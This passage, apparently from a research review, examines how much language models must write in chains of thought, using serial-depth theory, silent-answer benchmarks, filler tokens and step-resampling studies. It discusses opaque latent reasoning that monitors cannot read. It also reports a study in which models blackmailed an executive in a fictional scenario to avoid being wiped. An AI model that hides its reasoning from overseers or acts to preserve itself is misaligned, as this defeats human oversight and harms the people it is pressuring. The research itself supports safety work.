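Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the depth automatically. Its results are about 28 per cent higher than those they calculated by hand. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Both designs use roughly 11 or 12 billion parameters per token. The researchers conclude that using a mixture of experts probably lowers the depth, but much of the difference arises because their example has only 28 layers, while Gemma has 48.

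The figure of 4,490 counts single arithmetic operations, and a layer uses many of them on sums and normalisation within one step of a problem, so it doesn't mean that Gemma could follow 4,490 swaps. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. In a recurrent network, which passes hidden states from token to token, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model feeds hidden states back in place of tokens, and people can't read those states, its depth is that of one cycle multiplied by the number of cycles it runs without writing. If it stores unreadable vectors in a memory that lasts from one query to the next, its depth has no limit. The same reasoning applies to ordinary models if their written tokens stop being readable, because the whole chain of thought would then count as opaque.

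### How much information can move between positions

Some problems are hard for a single cycle even though they are shallow. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a limit on how much information attention can carry accurately from earlier positions to later ones. They split the input in two at an arbitrary point. The later part may receive a summary of *a* bits from the earlier part and look up *b* of the earlier tokens directly. Because attention runs only from earlier to later positions, the summary cannot depend on the later part. Computation is otherwise unlimited. A problem counts as easy if *a* and *b* can stay constant as the input grows.

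Tracking the ball under the cups is easy by this measure, because the summary only has to record the ball's current place, which takes 3 bits. Counting a vote is harder. One majority gate solves it, so it needs almost no depth, but the summary has to contain a tally, and a tally of 500 votes takes 9 bits. Checking whether a series of one-way flights leads from one city to another is the hardest of these. A flight near the start of the list may matter only because of another near the end, so a short summary can't preserve everything that might be relevant.

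GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models did well on the easy problems at every size tested but failed on fairly small versions of the hard ones. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did very well on the hard problems, using very many reasoning tokens. This agrees with a theorem in the same paper, which shows that a model can break any problem a computer can solve into simple steps by writing intermediate results. Each step needs at most a 2-bit summary and three looked-up tokens, though the problem may take impractically many steps.

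The test results support but don't prove the conjecture that models have a small, constant bandwidth. If the conjecture is right, the need account covers more than long calculations. A model may have to write a running tally, or copy out facts from different parts of a document, even when no step of the problem is deep.

### Written steps compared with latent ones

Xu and Sato compare written reasoning with latent designs, which repeat their computation without writing. They describe a problem as a graph in which each node is one operation and the links show which results it needs. A written chain evaluates the nodes one by one, so its number of steps grows with the size of the graph. A latent design can evaluate all the nodes at one level together, so its number of repetitions grows with the graph's depth. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven sums, which can be done in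 three rounds. The latent design needs a larger network, because its hidden states must hold all the results of a level at once.

Their experiments used a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. It solved the series of 64 moves in six loops. On arithmetic expressions, it was right 99.4 per cent of the time after four loops, while a network that wrote 64 steps was right 82.5 per cent of the time. Writing steps worked better for finding the least editing needed to turn one string of characters into another, with 94.8 per cent accuracy after 64 steps, compared with 90.7 per cent for the looped transformer after eight loops.

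Written reasoning also has a theoretical advantage because it allows repeated random sampling. A standard way to estimate how many solutions a problem has is to test random candidates. A model that writes can draw a candidate, record it and go on to the next. The latent designs in this comparison make random draws only when they produce an output token, so their computation between tokens is deterministic. Xu and Sato prove that a model that writes can solve some estimation problems that a latent model cannot solve with polynomially many silent repetitions. The proof assumes that some counting problems have fast randomized approximation methods but no equally good deterministic ones.

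An ordinary model also has to write something if its reasoning requires a random choice partway through, even if the problem is shallow.

### From the theorems to actual models

He and colleagues also posed their problem in words to the open-weight Qwen3 models. The prompt described an object, listed a series of rotations and explained what each rotation does from every starting position. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model named the final position correctly in 62 per cent of cases for four rotations and 29 per cent for eight. Without a chain of thought, no Qwen3 model got above 3 per cent for any number of rotations tested.

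The paper presents this as agreement with the theory, but a specially trained network with four layers follows 30 moves, so the limit on depth can't be what stopped a large model at four rotations. The Qwen3 models also failed without a chain on two other sets of moves, apparently because they had never learned the silent methods of fixed depth that exist for both. Even small networks trained directly on one of these two sets missed the silent method and were right only a quarter of the time on long inputs. In practice, a model can therefore need to write far more than the theorems require. The tank problem from the previous section takes three operations in sequence and one alongside them, so if a model with dozens of layers can't solve it silently, the reason is what the model has learned.

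Merrill and Sabharwal likewise warn that their positive results show that a suitable transformer exists, not that training will find it. The Qwen3 models illustrate this too, since none was right more than 7.5 per cent of the time beyond eight rotations, even with a full chain of thought. Boman (2026) adds in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the theoretical conclusions change with the assumptions about precision, attention and depth. He also cites work in which transformers used shallow shortcuts to reproduce step-by-step machines. A problem that people solve in 20 steps may therefore need far fewer in a network.

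Even where the theorems apply, they place few restrictions on the text. He and colleagues prove that a shallow computation must be able to get the answer from the question and the finished chain of thought at least as often as the model itself is right. For a long series of swaps, this rules out a chain that contains nothing about the swaps, but it allows a bare list of places, a list in code, or a list with a remark after every entry and a complete second check at the end. The theorems give no reason to expect one of these over another.

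## Experiments in which models must answer without writing

Theory does not settle the limits of actual models, so researchers measure them. They give a model a problem, prevent it from writing a chain of thought, and check its answer. To prevent the writing, they switch off the model's reasoning setting, cap the reply at a few dozen tokens, or start the reply for the model with "Answer:" so that the answer has to come next.

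### How long a problem can a model solve silently?

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, reports the broadest measurement. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, the use of software tools and some safety topics. For each benchmark, they wrote a prompt and restricted the output format so that the model could not produce reasoning tokens before its answer. The study extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author.

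To compare such different questions, the researchers used two scales of difficulty. One is the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil. They had recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest, after showing it examples of human times. The other scale is the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

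For each model, they then fitted a curve to its success rate as questions get harder. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the difficulty at which the curve crosses one half. For GPT-5.5 it is about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The time horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval of 167 to 691 days. The token horizon has doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571, but this interval leaves out uncertainty in the token scores. If the central trend continued, the time horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

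The three minutes do not equal three minutes of step-by-step thought, because some of the questions test factual recall, and a model may immediately retrieve what a person has to work out. Ward and colleagues accept that their figure measures reasoning imperfectly. They also consider it a lower bound, because being asked to answer immediately is unusual for a reasoning model and may lower its score.

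An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models may write before answering. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning. Deeper networks probably explain little of the slower progress without writing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that the serial depth available between readable points has grown only slowly in open-weight models in recent years. If the same is true of closed models, most of that progress comes from better use of the layers.

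### Gains by type of problem

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three open-weight models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks using two kinds of prompt. One asked for a direct answer, limited to 32 tokens, or 64 for competition mathematics and 256 for programming. The other asked for reasoning and allowed 2,048 tokens. Each range below gives the lowest and highest results among the three models.

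| Benchmark | Direct answer, % correct | With chain of thought, % correct | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8 to 39.9 | 73.6 to 93.8 | +53.9 to +68.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4.7 to 31.9 | 63.3 to 87.3 | +55.4 to +67.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 68.8 to 82.0 | 71.3 to 84.4 | +2.4 to +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 82.2 to 94.5 | 85.5 to 95.2 | 0.0 to +3.3 |
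| HumanEval (short programs) | 51.8 to 74.4 | 45.7 to 85.4 | −28.7 to +23.2 |

The large loss on programming occurred in the 7-billion-parameter model, and Kurtulush does not explain it. Even a direct answer to a programming question was a whole function, so the model could still use earlier lines of code to work out later ones. The small gains on the two knowledge tests are also hard to interpret, because models may have seen those questions in training.

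For mathematics, memory is a less likely explanation. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems, written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points. Silent accuracy also fell as problems needed more steps. The largest model silently solved 54 per cent of GSM8K problems with two or three calculator steps, but 18 per cent of those with four to six. On MATH, it solved 45.5 per cent of problems with one equation and 15.4 per cent of those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, it stayed between 82 and 89 per cent on MATH at every depth. (The same breakdown for programming is unreliable: its silent scores average about 16 per cent, while the overall figure for that model is 62.)

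These results fit the need account, but the length of the text fits it less well. Across the three models, written solutions on MATH averaged 558 tokens for one equation and 839 for seven or more, so at least seven times as many equations came with only about 50% more text. However, the number of equations is a rough guide to serial depth, and some of the 558 tokens may be there because the prompt asked for reasoning.

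*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) measured how much GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write when nobody asks them to reason step by step. It classed problems as easy or hard using Schnabel and colleagues' bandwidth measure, which concerns how much information has to move between positions. On hard problems, such as finding the majority in a series of votes, accuracy soon fell to chance level when reasoning was off or at its minimum. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly always right, and its reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the size of the problem. On easy problems, such as finding the largest number, both models were nearly perfect without reasoning, and with reasoning on they didn't write more as the problems grew.

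This is good evidence that need affects how much models write, but need doesn't explain the whole amount. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on a majority problem with 101 items, or 80 to 90 tokens per item, though keeping a running tally takes only a few per item.

### Questions with an unwritten middle term

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models often fail two-hop questions, like the one about the currency of Lima's country, although they can answer each half separately.

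The failure can persist even when the prompt contains every fact the model needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, told them which of the three shared a birth year with each of three other people, and asked when one of the latter was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. No model reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and changing the wording or answer format didn't help. If the model had first written which of the original three shared the person's birth year, it would only have had to look up that year.

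Much larger models can answer some two-hop questions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models for the last letter of a capital's name, for example the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Without writing the city's name, DeepSeek V3 answered 61 per cent of these questions correctly, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, answered 69 per cent correctly.

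### Filler tokens

Brauer and colleagues then put filler tokens, either dots or a sequence such as "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the answer. The prompt also included five solved examples with filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran similar tests on 13 models, with ten solved examples and the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives some results from both studies.

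| Task | Model | Without filler, % correct | With filler, % correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recalled number plus a given one | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Last letter of a capital | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 | Brauer and colleagues |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 | Brauer and colleagues |
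| Five to seven nested sums | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Five to seven nested sums | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Product of two four-digit numbers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Product of two four-digit numbers | GLM-5 | 42.2 | 39.2 | Baherwani and colleagues |

The benefit from filler tokens seems to be recent. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which replacing the chain of thought with dots did not help. They also report Greenblatt's finding that 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions, which have two unwritten middle terms. No one had trained these models specifically to use filler.

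Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the models compute over the dots. This method applies the network's final scoring step to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which token already scores highest. One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). On questions of this kind, the first number was most readable over the first few dots and the second over later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

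The answer also depends on the keys and values cached at the dots. For questions that add a given number to a recalled one, the researchers took the cached keys and values from one question and inserted them into another with a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. Unwritten results can therefore influence later output, contrary to the simplest version of the need account, in which a result must be in the text before the model can use it.

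Filler can help even when the model doesn't use it for hidden work on the problem. In one test on multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from attending to the question, and the filler still helped. Those positions can't have computed anything specific to the question, so the filler must have changed something else, perhaps how attention is spread over the text. Filler can also lower accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied correctly 90.6 per cent of the time without filler but almost never after lists of animals or colours, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. Where filler helped, the gains were small compared with those from a written chain of thought.

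### Repeating the question

Repeating the question often helps too. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven models the same prompt once or twice and asked for a direct answer. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. When the task was to name the 25th person in a list of 50, with the question after the list, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 per cent.

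Repeating the prompt probably helps because each token can attend only to earlier tokens. The hidden states above the names in the first copy can't contain anything about which name the question will ask for, but those in the second copy can. Leviathan and colleagues found that padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content. Differences in tasks and prompts may explain why Brauer and colleagues did find gains from dots, although both groups tested DeepSeek V3. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops, while Brauer and colleagues included solved examples with filler.

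Repeated text in a chain of thought may be useful even when it looks redundant. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often learn to restate parts of the user's request. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. This would be expected if restatements in the chain of thought already have the same effect. Writing "So the tank holds 240 litres and is one-third full" adds no fact, but it may give later cycles better hidden states to use.

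### Silent steps that models fail to learn

A model may fail to do a step without writing it down because training never taught it how. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with a path-finding task. Several chains of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the far end of one chain, and the model has to name the first point on that chain. It has to trace the chain back link by link, because no shortcut does better than guessing.

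The researchers trained each model on one chain length and graded only the final answer. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned to trace up to three steps. GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both much larger, learned to trace up to five. GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in the prompt, with its reasoning setting off. These figures are generous because the researchers counted a model as succeeding at a given length if its accuracy was detectably above chance.

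Models trained on five-step chains could follow chains of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. This means the models could carry out the longer calculation but couldn't discover it from right and wrong answers alone. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write the steps instead, it solved twenty-step chains after only 20 training updates. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, added a training signal for the intermediate steps, and models then solved at least five times as many steps on the same task without writing them.

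Two models with the same number of layers can therefore need different amounts of text for the same problem, depending on their training.

### Writing what one could do silently

When a model writes a step it could do silently, need alone doesn't explain why the step is there. Such cases are easy to find. *CODA* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, trained by the group-comparison method described under the reward account, that often restates simple school problems and talks through them at length. In one problem, Danny finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps at a park, and the model must work out how many more wrappers than caps he found. The problem also includes how many of each he now owns, which isn't needed for the answer. Once the model has picked out the right figures, it only has to compute 65 − 5. Ward and colleagues also remark that some models write out their reasoning when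 they don't have to.

However, GPT-5.5's 50 per cent horizon of three minutes means that it still gets about half of three-minute questions wrong when it can't write. Kurtulush's largest model solved 54 per cent of the word problems with two or three steps silently, and 95 per cent with a chain of thought. Writing on all of them therefore raises its accuracy, even though it would have got about half right anyway and may have no way to tell which. The clearest evidence against the need account comes from questions where silent accuracy is already close to the ceiling. The same model scored 94.5 per cent on the science questions without writing and 95.2 per cent with it.

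Most of these experiments also score whole problems, while the question of selection is about single steps. Suppose a model can do two additions silently but not six. On the longer problem it needs to write something, perhaps the running total after every second addition. If it writes all six totals, it needed only some of them, and the others are due to imitation, reward or another cause. Comparing accuracy with and without a chain of thought can't show that some totals were unnecessary, because it shows only that the model needed to write something.

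Newer models may write fewer such steps. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares how several models reason about the same problems. To check a division of 420,261 by 101, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote out the product 101 × 4161, while the newer GPT-6 Astra wrote little more than the figures and "yes". The need account predicts this if Astra can do more without writing. But the paper also quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports a lower "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning", so Astra could also have written less because it was less inclined to write.

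These experiments don't show that models do these steps silently in ordinary use. A prompt that demands an immediate answer may bring out a method that the model doesn't otherwise use. Brauer and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the hidden states of DeepSeek V3 as it solved equations. With filler dots, the intermediate values appeared in the order of the layers, spread across the dots, much as they did when the model answered in a single pass. When the model wrote its reasoning, each value became readable just before the position where the model wrote it, so in this task the model seems to have worked out the values as it wrote them.

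This objection doesn't refute the argument that need can't fully explain what a model writes, because that argument depends on what the model could have done. If a model can reliably reach the answer without writing a value, it didn't need to write the value, even if it used writing to compute it that time. But the model must be able to do this with an ordinary prompt. Adding ten solved examples, a row of dots or a second copy of the question may give it an ability it otherwise lacks. The fairest comparison keeps the prompt the same and changes only the reasoning setting. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, models still solved the easy problems nearly perfectly with reasoning off, so need doesn't explain what they wrote about those problems with reasoning on.

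## Experiments that change or remove written steps

To find out which steps in a chain of thought matter, researchers delete or alter one step in a chain the model has already written, or restart the model just before that step and let it write something else. If the answer changes, the step had some effect on it. If the answer stays the same, the step looks unnecessary, though the answer may have stayed the same for other reasons.

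In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote about four sentences before answering a multiple-choice question. In one test, they cut the chain after each sentence and made the model answer at once (forced answering). The chain changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. When the mistaken sentence used 20 per cent instead of 24, the original model calculated 6 per cent of the whole population instead of 7.2, and picked 4.67 because 6 wasn't among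 the options.

A chain of thought can influence the answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, writing one raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet cutting or altering it changed the answer more often than on any other task except algebra. An effect on the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the text. Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chains, and accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against the idea that the benefit came from information hidden in the phrasing.

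### Which sentences change the course of a solution

Reasoning models write much longer chains. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. The chains came from ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. About 33 per cent were calculations, 20 per cent recalled facts, 16 per cent were plans and 14 per cent expressed uncertainty or went back over earlier work.

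When the model was forced to answer partway through its reasoning, calculations changed the answer most. Bogdan and colleagues consider this result misleading because a forced answer depends only on what the model has written so far. If a plan leads to a decisive calculation ten sentences later, forcing an answer right after the plan will show no effect from the plan.

They therefore used resampling. To test a sentence, they let the model continue to a final answer 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. They discarded continuations from the first set whose new sentence meant much the same as the original, as judged by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. They then compared the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

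importance = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is an answer's share without the sentence, q is its share with the sentence, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose only two answers occur, and the correct one has a 40 per cent share without the sentence and an 80 per cent share with it. The importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be 0. Both sets of continuations start from the same text, and so from the same hidden states, which means any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the sentence.

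Plans and expressions of uncertainty were more important than calculations and recalled facts. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first got 20, reasoning that each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the expected accuracy rose sharply. The calculation gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. When the researchers resampled sentence 13, the alternatives included converting the first few digits directly, which led to a wrong answer. Forced answering did not detect the importance of sentence 13.

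Sentence 13 contains no interim result, so the need account can explain it only if a plan also counts as something the model must keep available. The model might have started on the decimal calculation without announcing it, and resampling doesn't test that possibility.

The resampled sentences also show how far the preceding text determines what comes next. Resampled calculations were usually close to the original, while resampled plans and doubts more often differed in meaning. Still, where the model had first expressed uncertainty, it usually did so again in different words. The preceding text seems to make a doubt likely at that point without determining what the doubt is about. This fits the uncertainty account, but also a learned habit of writing "wait" after certain kinds of statement.

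Bogdan and colleagues traced one such sequence in a problem about how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model had missed one 4 and wrote that the difference was 89 instead of 90. Writing this figure raised the probability of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points. The remark made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through each step again. The model didn't find the missing 4 when it checked.

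### Where later sentences direct their attention

The same researchers looked for a mechanism in the model's 1,920 attention heads. For each head, they averaged the attention that every sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Many heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some concentrate it on a few sentences. The researchers identified these using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest, and named them receiver heads. The heads' kurtosis was fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other.

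These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and least to calculations. The table compares this with the effect of resampling.

| Type of sentence | Example | Effect on the final answer | Attention from receiver heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." | High | High |
| Uncertainty | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." | High | High |
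| Checking | "Let me verify" | Low | High |
| Recalling a fact | "The formula for the area of a circle is" πr² | Low | Low |
| Calculating | Substituting r = 5 to get 25π | Low | Lowest |

The two measures agree only weakly. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads had an average within-chain rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 chains, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in rank. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it can receive, because sentences near the end share attention with many earlier ones.

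Disabling heads gives more direct evidence that receiver heads matter. Disabling 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 64 to 28 per cent, while disabling 512 mostly non-receiver heads in the same layers lowered it to 37 per cent. With 256 heads disabled, the difference was only 4 points.

A third method, attention suppression, keeps the text intact but stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence. The researchers measure how much this changes the probabilities of the later tokens. In the hexadecimal problem, blocking the sentence in which the model decided to check its answer of 20 affected two much later sentences, one stating the new result of 19 and one explaining the discrepancy. Over all the chains, the effects of suppression correlated with those of resampling at 0.20, or at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. The model never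 encounters a gap like this in what it can attend to in ordinary use, so some of the effect may be disruption.

### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to find steps that the model writes but doesn't use. They call a step decorative if changing it hardly affects the answer, and they measure this with a True-Thinking Score. To alter a step, they move its numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers. They then make the model answer straight after the step and record the probability of its original final answer.

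They do this under two conditions. With the earlier steps intact, the change in probability indicates whether the step was necessary. With the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, it indicates whether the step can lead the model to the answer without their support. The score is the average size of the two changes:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

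Here y is the model's original final answer, s is the step, C is the text before it, and a prime marks an altered version. In the tank problem, one step might be "240 − 80 = 160 litres", and the answer is 16 minutes. To use invented numbers, suppose that altering this step lowers the probability of "16" from 0.70 to 0.40 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.35 to 0.25 when they are altered. The changes are 0.30 and 0.10, so the score is 0.20. A closing check such as "16 × 10 = 160, correct" might produce changes of 0.002 and 0.006, for a score of 0.004. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so a mistaken step that misleads the model also counts as one the model uses.

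On the MATH benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that nearly 60 per cent of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 per cent from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were calculations. Decorative steps were mixed in with influential ones, although later steps scored higher on average. In a 7-billion-parameter model working on harder competition problems, only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3.

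To check that the low-scoring steps could be removed together as well as one at a time, the researchers cut the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's chains and prompted the model with the rest. Accuracy hardly fell, but it dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own chains with the lowest-scoring half removed. On MATH, its solutions averaged 488 tokens instead of 732, and it still got 88 per cent right. (The paper's text calls this a 66 per cent reduction, but its table shows a reduction of one third.) On GSM8K, the school word problems, the average fell from 349 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 76 to 87 per cent. Training on chains that the model had written more concisely shortened its MATH solutions almost as much, but accuracy fell to 79 per cent, so it mattered which steps were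 removed.

This is better evidence than the scores against the idea that a model writes only what it needs, because the retrained model leaves text out. Much of what it used to write was unnecessary, unless the training also taught it to do more steps without writing them. That seems unlikely with only 300 examples, but the study didn't test the model's accuracy without written steps before and after training.

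Whether a model uses a step also depends on the model's hidden states. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state at steps that scored 0 from the average at steps that scored at least 0.9. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states at a step should make the model rely on that step, and subtracting it should make the model disregard the step. They tested this on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had ignored an erroneous step and answered correctly, adding the vector made it answer incorrectly 14 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Adding a random vector did so 2 to 22 per cent of the time.

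The reverse test is less convincing. Subtracting the vector often corrected answers that an erroneous step had made wrong, but subtracting random vectors corrected many too, in one case 77 per cent compared with 91 per cent for the original vector. All of these figures are for whichever layer worked best. Still, the vector came from one set of problems and worked on others, and adding it nearly tripled the attention that the step received. Whether a written step affects the answer can therefore depend on the model's internal state.

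### Keeping only the intermediate results

If much of the wording is dispensable, a model may need to write only the interim results. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do long multiplication and to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. They used up to 90,000 worked examples for each problem size. The model was nearly always right when it wrote a chain of thought, but without one it began to struggle at multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

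The full chains for multiplication contained lines such as "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1". The researchers removed the words from the training examples, leaving only "7*2 4 1", and a model trained on these shorter chains did at least as well. This shows that the task doesn't require the words, though a model trained with them might still use them.

The results can also take a form other than ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues gave the model a latent token, a single position that holds a vector instead of a word. For multiplication, the vector had 20 entries, ten for the digit and ten for the carry, and accuracy was almost the same as with the full text. On the grid task, where each vector had to hold a larger number, accuracy fell by 9 per cent on four-by-five grids.

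Merging results, however, worked only when the numbers were small. In the grid task, the best total for a square is its own number plus the larger of the totals above it and to its left, so each written value needs one comparison and one addition. When the researchers merged neighbouring totals into one latent token, the model had to do up to three such operations before producing the next token. It could still do this for totals of one or two digits, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero for larger ones. The need account predicts such a limit.

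Zhu and colleagues also altered one value in a finished chain and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, the first carry is 2 and the product is 59,451. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59,471, as a program would if someone changed a variable partway through. This happened in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication problems, and more often on the grid task.

Nearly half of the failures came from shortcuts. In one problem, the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000 digit by digit, and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model adjusted the next digit but still gave the product as 7,967,000, apparently by copying the number instead of assembling it from the digits it had written. The imitation account easily explains why the model wrote digits and carries it didn't use, since every training example included them. This training also limits what the experiment can show about selection,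 because the researchers had decided in advance what the model would write.

### What editing the text can miss

If a chain states twice that 160 litres remain, changing either statement leaves the other in place, so each looks useless even though the model depends on one of them. Zhao and colleagues' score partly guards against this by altering the numbers in earlier steps, but that doesn't help when the chain repeats a plan or argument. Removing half the steps is a stronger test, although one copy of a repeated point may remain in the other half. A model may also treat an altered number as a mistake and silently correct it, which would give a low score to a step it uses.

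A model may also write the removed content later in the chain. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the content stayed out. They analysed chains that ended in blackmail, from a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed what the models did. Removing plans had a larger effect. Ordinary resampling had hidden this difference because removed content could reappear, which made all types of sentence seem roughly equally important.

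Edited text is also text that the model wouldn't have written, so edits can understate how much a kind of sentence matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail chains. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Edits can also overstate a sentence's importance. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes seven kinds of change to the chains of nine reasoning models, on 600 problems that all nine had solved. Changes of style alone could make it harder for a model to get back to the right answer.

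Some influences are spread across so many steps that tests on single steps miss them. Macar and colleagues gave a model questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied progressively longer openings of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The probability of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when the hint was present.

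The choice of test affects which steps look decorative. Zhao and colleagues force an answer immediately after each step. The same procedure missed sentence 13 in the hexadecimal problem, so their score would probably class that sentence as decorative. Their percentages are best read as the share of steps with little immediate effect on the answer, though some of those steps may still have shaped what the model wrote next.

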